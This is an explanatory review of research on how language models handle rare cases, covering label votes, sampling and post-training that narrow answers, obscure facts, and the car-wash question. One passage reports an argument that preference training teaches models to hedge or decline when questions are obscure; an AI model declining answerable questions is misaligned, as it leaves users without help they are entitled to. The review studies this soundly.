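These calculations assume that the majority view is correct. If 60% of people hold the same misconception, a majority vote of three people gives the wrong label 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 gives it 98% of the time. This is likely to happen with rare exceptions, because people who don't know about an exception tend to apply the usual rule. Collecting more votes would then make the wrong label more likely.

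In other cases there may be no single right answer. Plank considers a majority vote reasonable for deciding whether a picture contains a bird, but not whether a comment is toxic. If 60% of people find a comment toxic and 40% don't, it no longer makes sense to call either label wrong, and the labels should be judged by how well they represent the split.

When labels are decided by majority vote, adding voters makes the labels reflect disagreement less accurately. If 60% of people consider a certain kind of comment toxic, and one person labels each of many such comments, about 60% of the labels will be "toxic", which matches opinion. With three votes per comment the figure rises to 65%, and with 101 it reaches 98%, so the 40% minority view nearly disappears from the data. A model trained on single judgements with log loss could learn the 60–40 division if it saw enough comments of that kind.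 If it saw only one, it couldn't tell whether people disagreed about it unless the data recorded the full spread of answers.

Some researchers remove examples on which people disagree. Plank points out that this wastes data and can make a model perform worse. If these examples tend to be unusual, removing them leaves the model even fewer rare cases to learn from.

A language model pretrained on ordinary text can learn from conflicting statements in roughly the proportions in which people write them, because no vote has reduced them to one answer. Labelled examples and tests introduce votes and single official answers.

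### Rare examples and wrong labels look alike

During training, a model may give a low probability to the correct label on a picture of an unusual horse, just as it does to the label "donkey" on a picture of a horse. In both cases, what it has learned from other pictures points to a different label. This makes it hard to tell useful singletons (correct examples of a kind that appears only once in the data) from noise.

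D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) created this situation on purpose in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photos in 10 and 100 categories, and arranged each training set so that 60% of the pictures were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had randomly shuffled labels. In one version, the typical pictures appeared twice and the atypical ones once. In the other, the atypical pictures were the 20% that fitted least well with the rest of the collection, according to an existing measure.

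While training an image classifier, the researchers ranked the pictures by the probability it gave to each one's label. Atypical and mislabelled pictures overlapped heavily in the ranking, and by the end of training it could no longer separate them. A developer who cleaned the data by discarding the lowest-ranked pictures would also have discarded many of the rare examples.

The researchers then gave the model altered copies of the pictures, flipped or slightly cropped. These extra views help the model connect an unusual picture with others in its category, but they help much less with a mislabeled picture because its label still conflicts with everything else. When the researchers altered every picture, the unusual pictures separated from the mislabeled ones, but the two groups began to overlap again late in training as the model memorized wrong labels. When they altered only the 20% of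 pictures with the lowest probabilities, the groups stayed apart throughout training.

On the version of CIFAR-10 with repeated pictures, altering only the difficult pictures also raised accuracy from 60.7% to 83.1%, compared with 67.7% when the researchers altered every picture. On CIFAR-100, altering every picture worked better, giving 54.3% compared with 48.8% for altering only the difficult ones. The method that best separated the two groups therefore didn't always produce the most accurate model.

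Shuffled labels are also easier to detect than real disagreement. A random label is often absurd, such as "truck" for a frog. An annotator who gives a minority answer usually has a reason for it, and others may give the same answer in similar cases. Such labels would form a pattern that a model could learn from extra views, as it learns a valid exception. More copies of a picture also can't settle a question on which people disagree.

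### Is rarity what divides people?

These studies measured how disagreement varies with typicality, the type of claim and models' errors. They didn't count how often each case occurs in the world or in training data, so the link between disagreement and rarity is mostly an inference. It is plausible where unusual cases separate features that normally occur together, as with the zebra that looks like a horse. But typicality is not the same as frequency, and people can easily agree about an atypical case, as they do that a penguin is a bird.

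Hampton asked 20 more students to mark any item they didn't know and to choose an answer for each of the others: "member", "non-member", or the hedged answers "technically a member" and "technically not a member". The bird list contained seven items that at least one student didn't know, but students hedged only about 8% of their answers. They knew every item on the clothing and furniture lists, yet hedged 28% of their answers for clothing and 22% for furniture. Across all 17 categories, students didn't hedge more in those with more unfamiliar items. But they skipped the items they didn't know, so the comparison leaves out any disagreement that ignorance would have caused.

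*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain* (Choi, 2026) tested whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" make people disagree about items in ChaosNLI, and found that they accounted for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. A similar analysis could test the effect of how common the situation described in each sentence is, although ChaosNLI would be a poor place to start because it consists mainly of items already known to be contested.

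Disagreement is more likely to matter for unusual events that call for judgement than for rare cases with a clear answer. Even careful annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a driver should leave the road to avoid a falling scooter. But records show when a little-known councillor held office, even if people may not know the dates, and people don't disagree about whether penguins fly or whether a car has to be at the car wash.

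## Why do a chatbot's answers vary less than the text it learned from?

A model can learn how often a rare answer occurs and still never give it. Pretraining produces probabilities, post-training changes them, and a rule chosen by developers turns them into words. The last two steps both tend to favour whatever was already likely.

### From probabilities to words

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing output, always picks the most likely option, so the second answer never appears. Plain sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it gives the second answer one time in ten.

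Many systems use something in between. A setting called temperature, $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which turns 90/10 into about 99/1. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots and gives about 75/25.

Other rules remove the least likely words altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ at 0.9, the 90% answer reaches the threshold alone, so the rule drops the 10% answer. Min-p sampling keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is 0.1, the threshold here is 9%, so the rule keeps the 10% answer.

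In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, top-p sampling at 0.9 would discard about 6,240 kinds. Top-k sampling with $k = 50$ would discard 54% of the total probability.

Developers have a good reason to cut the tail of unlikely words, because some of them are nonsense. If each word had a 1% chance of being nonsense, about 95% of 300-word answers would contain at least one nonsense word. But Badhe and colleagues point out that cutting the tail often also removes the right word for an obscure fact.

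Sampling more randomly is a poor way to reduce wrong answers. If a question has one right answer and the model gives two candidates well-calibrated probabilities of 90% and 10%, always choosing the likelier one (greedy decoding) is right 90% of the time, while sampling is right only 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). The lack of variety matters more when many answers are good, as with jokes, or when someone wants the answers to reflect a range of opinion.

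### Matching a distribution or seeking its peak

Post-training can narrow the probabilities before any sampling takes place. One way to see how is through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and gives different results depending on which comes first. If $p$ is the target and $q$ is the model,

$$D(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad D(q\|p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} .$$

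The first is the forward KL divergence and the second is the reverse. Minimizing log loss is the same as minimizing the forward divergence from the data to the model. For a target of 90/10, the two measures give:

| Model's probabilities | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99/1 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0.11 |

Under the forward divergence, giving a rare answer zero probability is the worst possible mistake, so a model that can't match its target tends to spread its probability widely. The same mistake adds little to the reverse divergence, and a model trained to minimize that tends to concentrate on a peak of the target instead.

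Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, has a different aim from either. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximizing reward alone leads a model to produce only the single best response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is most often $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence, and the ideal result is then

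$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for response $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety comes mostly from the target, not from the reverse divergence. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either divergence, but the formula shows that the target often has only one. If one response earns 0.1 more reward than another and $\beta$ is 0.001, a setting they describe as common, the odds in its favour are multiplied by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. If two responses earn exactly the same reward, the odds between them don't change, so a 90/10 split stays 90/10 for any $\beta$.

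The direction of the penalty may still matter in practice, since real training doesn't reach the ideal result. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a forward penalty kept several styles of solution, while those trained with a reverse penalty kept only one.

### The preference for familiar text

If equal rewards preserve the odds, something has to make the rewards unequal for the tail to shrink. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters do this by preferring familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in ratings typicality bias, and they model it by adding a term to the reward:

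$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log probability serves as the measure of how typical the response is. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

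Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. If two answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become proportional to 0.81 and 0.01, or about 99% and 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect, but here the effect is built into the model.

A rare answer can still become the most likely one if it is better and raters notice. To match the probability of an answer that starts out nine times as likely, it needs a true advantage of $(\alpha+\beta)\ln 9$. Without the bias it would need only $\beta \ln 9$, so the bias doubles the required advantage when $\alpha = \beta$.

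Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another pretrained model.

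This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show why. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so the preference could be partly justified. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response.

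### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also tested a workaround that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The idea is that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for five is a varied set. The prompt can also ask for unlikely responses, such as those with probabilities below 0.10.

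In creative writing, this raised a measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary requests. When asked to name a US state, models usually repeated a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down probabilities for the states, their averages over ten attempts closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The model had evidently retained a distribution that its single answers didn't reflect. However, that distribution was the frequency of mentions in text, with all the distortions of reporting bias.

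Listing several answers may matter more than writing down their probabilities. People rated how different two jokes were on a four-point scale. The average was 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 when the model listed five jokes, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. The gap was wider for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as asking for a list of all the answers, or somewhat worse.

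In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. When it had to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

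A higher temperature wouldn't have restored the lost variation. On some tests, the model's log odds for its most likely answer were about 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Getting back to a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, but users could set it no higher than 2.

### Which stage narrows the answers?

Much of the narrowing happens before raters compare responses, so it must have a cause other than typicality bias in their ratings. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems that Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote at each stage of its training. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. Instruction tuning reduced the score to 20.8%, and training on preferences then reduced it to 10.8%.

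Jang and colleagues found a similar progression in OLMo-2. They measured the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the requested distribution. This share was 24% for the pretrained model, 32% after instruction tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was already poor at the task, and later training made it worse. Not all further training has this effect. For Qwen2.5, the share was 20% after pretraining and 17% after training on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data, but 54% for the instruction-following version.

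The choice of examples for instruction tuning seems to greatly affect how much variety is lost at that stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series, through the same sequence of stages. One version imitated worked answers from just two other models, and its responses lost 62% of their variety in meaning during instruction tuning. The other went on to imitate a broader mixture of sources and was only 38% below the pretrained model at the end of that stage, but preference training removed a further 23%. The two versions finished with about the same variety. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93%, though they were much less accurate.

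Log loss works as usual during instruction tuning, so a model can imitate two sources faithfully and still lose most of the variety it learned from the web.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Models trained on similar text and given similar post-training may have the same most common answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity, with identical responses scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

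In the study's best-known example, the researchers asked models for a metaphor about time and reported two main groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses, and the rest included many less common comparisons, such as a sculptor and a pickpocket. In data from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in only 3.3%. The responses were indeed concentrated, but around one dominant idea rather than two.

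Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of responses for comparison. These pairs score between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity, but most of them answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. So part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, and part remains unexplained.

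People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may partly reflect a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models' responses with human answers to the same prompts and found, across languages, that the models' responses formed dense clusters while the human answers were spread thinly over the same region. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in structure. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that models' answers vary less than people's, though they don't identify the cause.

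Rewording a request can make a chatbot's answers less concentrated on one idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for surprising metaphors or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Less variety, more right answers

Answers can lack variety and still be right about rare cases. Fifty replies about getting to the car wash could be identical and all correctly say to drive, or be worded differently and all wrongly advise walking. Karouzos and colleagues therefore checked how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

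Narrowing a model's answers harms accuracy when the most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single greedy answer, because the models gave the misconception most often.

But post-training can also make an unlikely right answer the most likely one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% and a wrong one has 90%, and that training gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the right answer's probability rises to more than 99.9% under the formula for the ideal result. The distribution is narrower, and the model is almost always right.

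*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers to factual questions, without letting them reason first, and then tested them on facts that weren't in this training. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 31.4% for Llama, from 21.1% to 27.5% for OLMo and from 17.0% to 22.3% for Qwen. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for each model.

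Before training, the researchers also sampled 128 answers to each question. On another set of questions, training corrected about half of the models' errors when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in those samples, but only 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. With 256 attempts, the original models could produce most of the answers that the trained models gave on the first attempt, so training had mainly made existing knowledge easier to retrieve. Accuracy hardly changed on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models were rarely right before training.

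These results count against the general claim that post-training makes models worse at rare knowledge. Badhe and colleagues argue that training on human preferences has this effect because it teaches models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. That may be true of some training, but declining to answer is a different failure from giving the usual answer, and it is sometimes the right response.

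Large models may also often have rare knowledge that they don't express. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them, but failed on 25% to 33% when asked ordinary questions and answering without reasoning first. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Wikipedia is probably much better represented in training data than most sources of obscure facts, so models may lack a larger share of the facts found elsewhere.

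## Do language models reason worse about unfamiliar things and events?

Calderon and colleagues found that large models often store obscure facts that they can't recall directly. But most everyday questions require more than one fact, and some common sense to connect them. A model that gets such a question wrong may lack a fact, fail to recall it, or reason badly from it.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

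Early studies of unfamiliar subjects mostly tested recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. To find documents relevant to the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted those that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, since when they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information.

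BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The subject's fame alone didn't explain the difference. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was unrelated to how many documents mentioned just one of the names, so a model can fail on a rare fact about a famous person.

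The models did worst on the questions with the fewest related documents, but probably not simply because those questions are harder, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on them.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. The second time, they removed every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which was about 30% of the training data. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that previously had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the first model already did badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall. When the researchers let models consult a retrieved document, accuracy depended less on how often the fact appeared in training.

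### The same rule for famous and obscure subjects

CoLoTa and CommonWhy test whether a model can use common sense about unfamiliar subjects, which trivia questions don't show. They apply the same everyday rules to famous and obscure subjects. If a model applies a rule correctly to Barack Obama but not to a little-known councillor, it can evidently use the rule, so the difference must come from the subject.

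The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models tested.

| Model | Test | Famous subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | CoLoTa, yes/no questions | 88% | 67% |
| OpenAI o1 | CoLoTa, true/false claims | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 | CoLoTa, yes/no questions | 65% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | CoLoTa, true/false claims | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 | CommonWhy | 43.4% | 39.2% |
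| GPT-5.1 | CommonWhy | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | CommonWhy | 68.5% | 67.9% |

On CoLoTa, o1's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the subjects were obscure, yet it still answered at least 97% of the time instead of abstaining. The fall in accuracy probably understates the problem, because a guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time. If o1 could answer some questions without guessing and guessed on the rest, 88% accuracy would mean that it could answer 76% without guessing, and 67% accuracy would mean that it could answer only 34%.

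The gaps on *CommonWhy* are much smaller. With 7,500 questions in each half of the test, chance could easily produce a gap as small as o3's, though not one as large as GPT-5.1's. Newer models may handle obscure subjects better, but this can explain only part of the difference, because Llama 3.3 was tested on both benchmarks and its gap was also far smaller on CommonWhy.

One reason may be that CoLoTa changed more than the names. Toroghi and colleagues also reworded vague questions and made some harder. In one case, they replaced Tokyo with a person born in an obscure city, so the model had to work out the city first. They also changed the claim "All nuns act in holy ways" to one about whether a particular nun, Léocadie Gascoin, considered her job holy. CommonWhy is a cleaner comparison because both halves come from the same rules, with names filled in from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

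CommonWhy may also understate the effect of obscurity. Its famous half consists of the subjects with more entries in Wikidata, and many of these may not be very famous. Its questions also give away part of the answer. For example, one question is why Katarina Barley, a German politician, wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK. A model with no information about her can infer from the question that she doesn't need one and guess that her nationality is the reason. A yes/no question wouldn't reveal that she doesn't need a visa. Consistent with this, even the answers that counted as correct contained unsupported facts, more often when the subject was obscure.

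### Two versions of the same fact

A little-known detail can also concern a famous subject. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for details on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They searched pages that a standard quality filter would exclude from training data, because facts on those pages are likely to be rare. They kept only disagreements in which independent sources supported both versions, which left 1,094 questions about 402 disagreements.

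They then asked 32 models the questions and told them to give every version they recalled. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions for 52% of the questions, only one for 45%, and failed on 2%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well. The leading models therefore nearly always gave at least one version, but often left out the other.

Frequency seems to affect which version the models left out. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each version in a large collection of web text. When the more common version had more support, models failed less often but were more likely to give only that version. They were more likely to give both when the rarer version had more support. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the rarer version went with a 15-point rise in complete answers. This is only a correlation, and the collection may differ from the models' training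 data.

Leaving out one version of an answer isn't always a mistake. For example, a model loses credit if it gives only the corrected figure for the votes a New Zealand marriage bill received at its first reading, because a complete answer has to include both 78 and 80. But giving both dates for Mother Teresa is more useful, since models that did so usually explained that she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th.

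### Unlikely and impossible events

To handle unusual events, a model has to distinguish what rarely happens from what can't happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* tested this with sentences that differ by one word. The following words complete the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...":

| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the rest of the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
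| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

For each pair of these sentences, the researchers counted a language model as correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. They used only pretrained models without post-training because they wanted to measure what the models predict, not how they answer questions.

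The hardest comparison was between a possible but unrelated word and an impossible but related one, such as "guest" and "medication". No model did better than chance in either English or Mandarin.

The researchers also tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training to see whether size or further training would help. The models generally improved at the other comparisons, but on the hardest one they never did better than chance, and the larger models seemed to get worse as training went on.

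In a statistical analysis, relatedness, typicality and the frequency of the word itself each affected accuracy separately, so rarity is only part of the explanation. Relying on related words is usually a good way to predict text, since people seldom write sentences made up of unrelated words.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* describes an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues that controlled for word association. In one example, someone who has forgotten a pillow on a camping trip fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. Both words are about equally related to the story, but only leaves would work. BERT and RoBERTa couldn't consistently tell the difference, while GPT-3 on average gave the possible versions a higher probability. GPT-3 had apparently learned something about what objects can be used for, so a model that fails with "guest" and "medication" may have similar knowledge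 but be influenced more by word associations.

Both experiments measure only the probability that models assign to text. A chatbot might correctly say that medication can't discover anything, even if the pretrained model behind it assigns a fairly high probability to a sentence in which medication discovers something. The test sentences also cover only one kind of impossibility, a lifeless object doing something only a living thing can do.

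### Explaining what seldom happens

A model may handle an unlikely event better once someone tells it that the event happened. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) asked people and GPT-4 to explain unlikely outcomes. In one example, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and really dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. A possible explanation is that he doesn't want to disappoint his partner. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of tests that ask for explanations, describes this test as requiring less stereotypical answers.

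Raters then chose between a person's explanation and GPT-4's, without being asked for a correct answer. For outcomes from one source, they preferred the person's explanation in 31% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 32%, and the rest were ties. For outcomes from the other source, they preferred the person's in 19% and GPT-4's in 43%. GPT-4 was therefore at least as good as people at explaining unlikely outcomes, though its explanations were slightly less varied.

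The best explanations were the ones that people drafted and GPT-4 expanded. Raters preferred them to GPT-4's own by 43% to 20% on the first source and by 28% to 23% on the second. In one story, the electricity fails during a concert, but people then dance in a well-lit room. GPT-4 proposed that someone in the audience had a powerful flashlight. The human draft said that the people found the light switch, and GPT-4 expanded this into a manager finding the circuit breaker and restoring the power.

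In a small sample, the combined explanations had a bigger advantage when the outcome was less likely, which might mean that people are better at thinking of unusual causes. But the combined explanations were also two to three times as long as GPT-4's own, so raters may just have liked the extra detail. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on ordinary outcomes, so their results can't show whether GPT-4 was worse at explaining unlikely ones. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) has since extended the task to real images.

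*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) compared common and rare cases using LINK, a method that builds both kinds of case from rules with blanks. One rule is that a person allergic to something can't eat a dish that contains it. A language model generates ways to fill each blank in turn, and a second model removes false ones. A third ranks the rest by probability, and LINK puts the least probable in the rare set and the most probable in the common set. Simply asking GPT-4 to use less frequent terms didn't work, because its statements were still about as probable as usual.

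The researchers gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. One common pair was about whether a bag that can hardly hold a clarinet could hold an upright piano. The matching rare pair used a pandeiro and a dhak, two kinds of drum, instead. GPT-4's score fell from 23.6% on common pairs to 18.7% on rare ones, a relative drop of 21%. People scored 83.1% and 82.4%, but they could use search engines, so their scores are weak evidence of how well people reason about things they can't look up.

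GPT-4's scores were so low because a model had to judge a pair correctly in all 13 wordings of the question. If its errors on different wordings were independent, accuracies of 89.5% and 87.9% on each wording would produce the two scores. A model's errors probably tend to occur together, but the example shows how a strict scoring rule can turn a small weakness into a large relative drop. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4 may not have memorized the rarer facts well. CommonWhy, which also fills in the blanks in everyday rules, later found relative drops of only about 6% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for o3.

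### Missing facts, failed recall or faulty reasoning?

CoLoTa's separate scores for facts and reasoning suggest that most of o1's problem was with facts. Toroghi and colleagues checked the facts in its written answers against Wikidata, and also checked whether each step followed from the earlier ones. With two worked examples in the prompt, o1's scores were:

| | Famous subjects | Obscure subjects |
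|---|---|---|
| Questions: correct facts | 98% | 58% |
| Questions: valid reasoning | 95% | 79% |
| Claims: correct facts | 100% | 70% |
| Claims: valid reasoning | 100% | 85% |

The reasoning scores also fell. A lack of facts doesn't directly explain this, since a step can follow logically from a false statement. Longer answers could explain part of the drop even if o1 reasoned equally well about both kinds of subject. Some of the obscure versions needed extra steps, and an answer's reasoning counted as valid only if every step was valid. If each step has a 97% chance of being valid, an answer with three steps is fully valid about 91% of the time and one with six steps about 83% of the time. The reasoning score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, fell by only one or two points, so an obscure name doesn't always disrupt a model's reasoning.

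If models did worse on obscure subjects only because they lacked facts, supplying those facts should close the gap. *CommonWhy* tests KGR, a method that has a model make claims and then corrects them against Wikidata. With KGR, GPT-5.1 scored 62.3% on famous subjects and 56.2% on obscure ones, a larger gap than without it. This suggests that missing facts are not the only problem, but the evidence is weak because KGR corrects the claims a model makes and may not supply the facts it leaves out.

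Calderon and colleagues separated missing facts from failed recall more carefully. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it in at least one of two tasks that included the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four ordinary questions about it. Two of these asked about the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and the other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at that venue.

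These definitions are reasonable, but they make stored facts look more common than known ones even if a model does equally well on every task. Suppose a model succeeds independently on each task, with a 97% chance for popular facts and a 90% chance for obscure ones. It would appear to store 99.9% of popular facts and 99% of obscure ones, but to know only 89% and 66%. The researchers found a similarly small gap in storage and large gap in recall. The effect would be smaller in practice, because a model that can answer one question about a fact can probably answer the others.

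Other results in the same study are better evidence of failed recall. Models did worse on reversed questions than on the original ones, but equally well on both when they could choose from a list, so they evidently had the information but had trouble producing it. Reasoning before answering also helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. In Pan and colleagues' test, too, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. But reasoning didn't always help. Qwen3.5, with 4 billion parameters, at first gave both reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death, but with reasoning it gave only the more common one and wrongly added that no reputable source disagreed.

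The evidence suggests that models do worse on obscure subjects mainly because they lack the relevant facts or, often in the largest models, fail to recall them. The causes are harder to separate for unusual events, because a model may have to work out what would happen from general knowledge instead of recalling it. A cleaner test would state all the relevant facts in the question and vary only how unusual the situation is. If accuracy still fell as situations became more unusual, neither missing facts nor failed recall could be the reason.

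## Why do language models apply the usual rule when one detail overturns it?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

This exception reverses a default, like the penguin that can't fly. The question puts familiar parts together in a rare combination.

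Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the error. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question twenty times, and every answer was wrong. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 19 times. The follow-up question was a strong hint, but the model could hardly have used it without some knowledge that the car had to be there.

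The error was also widespread. Wunderlich gave the original question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and 11 answered correctly. When each model answered ten times, five were always right and 33 were never right. The overall share of right answers fell only from 21% to 20%, although Wunderlich describes the repeated test as showing worse results. The wrong answers mostly praised walking as quick, efficient and good for the environment. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Two Perplexity models chose driving on the grounds that producing food to replace the calories burned by walking causes pollution.

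### What people answer

Wunderlich works with Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Opper had another company, Rapidata, give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. Opper uses the results to promote its product. Wunderlich doesn't say who the people were or how carefully they answered. If a fifth of them answered at random, about 77% of the others chose to drive.

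Even so, more than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey got the car wash question wrong, or read it differently. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) that every human immediately sees the answer to a similar question about returning a rental car. The paper has no formal human baseline.

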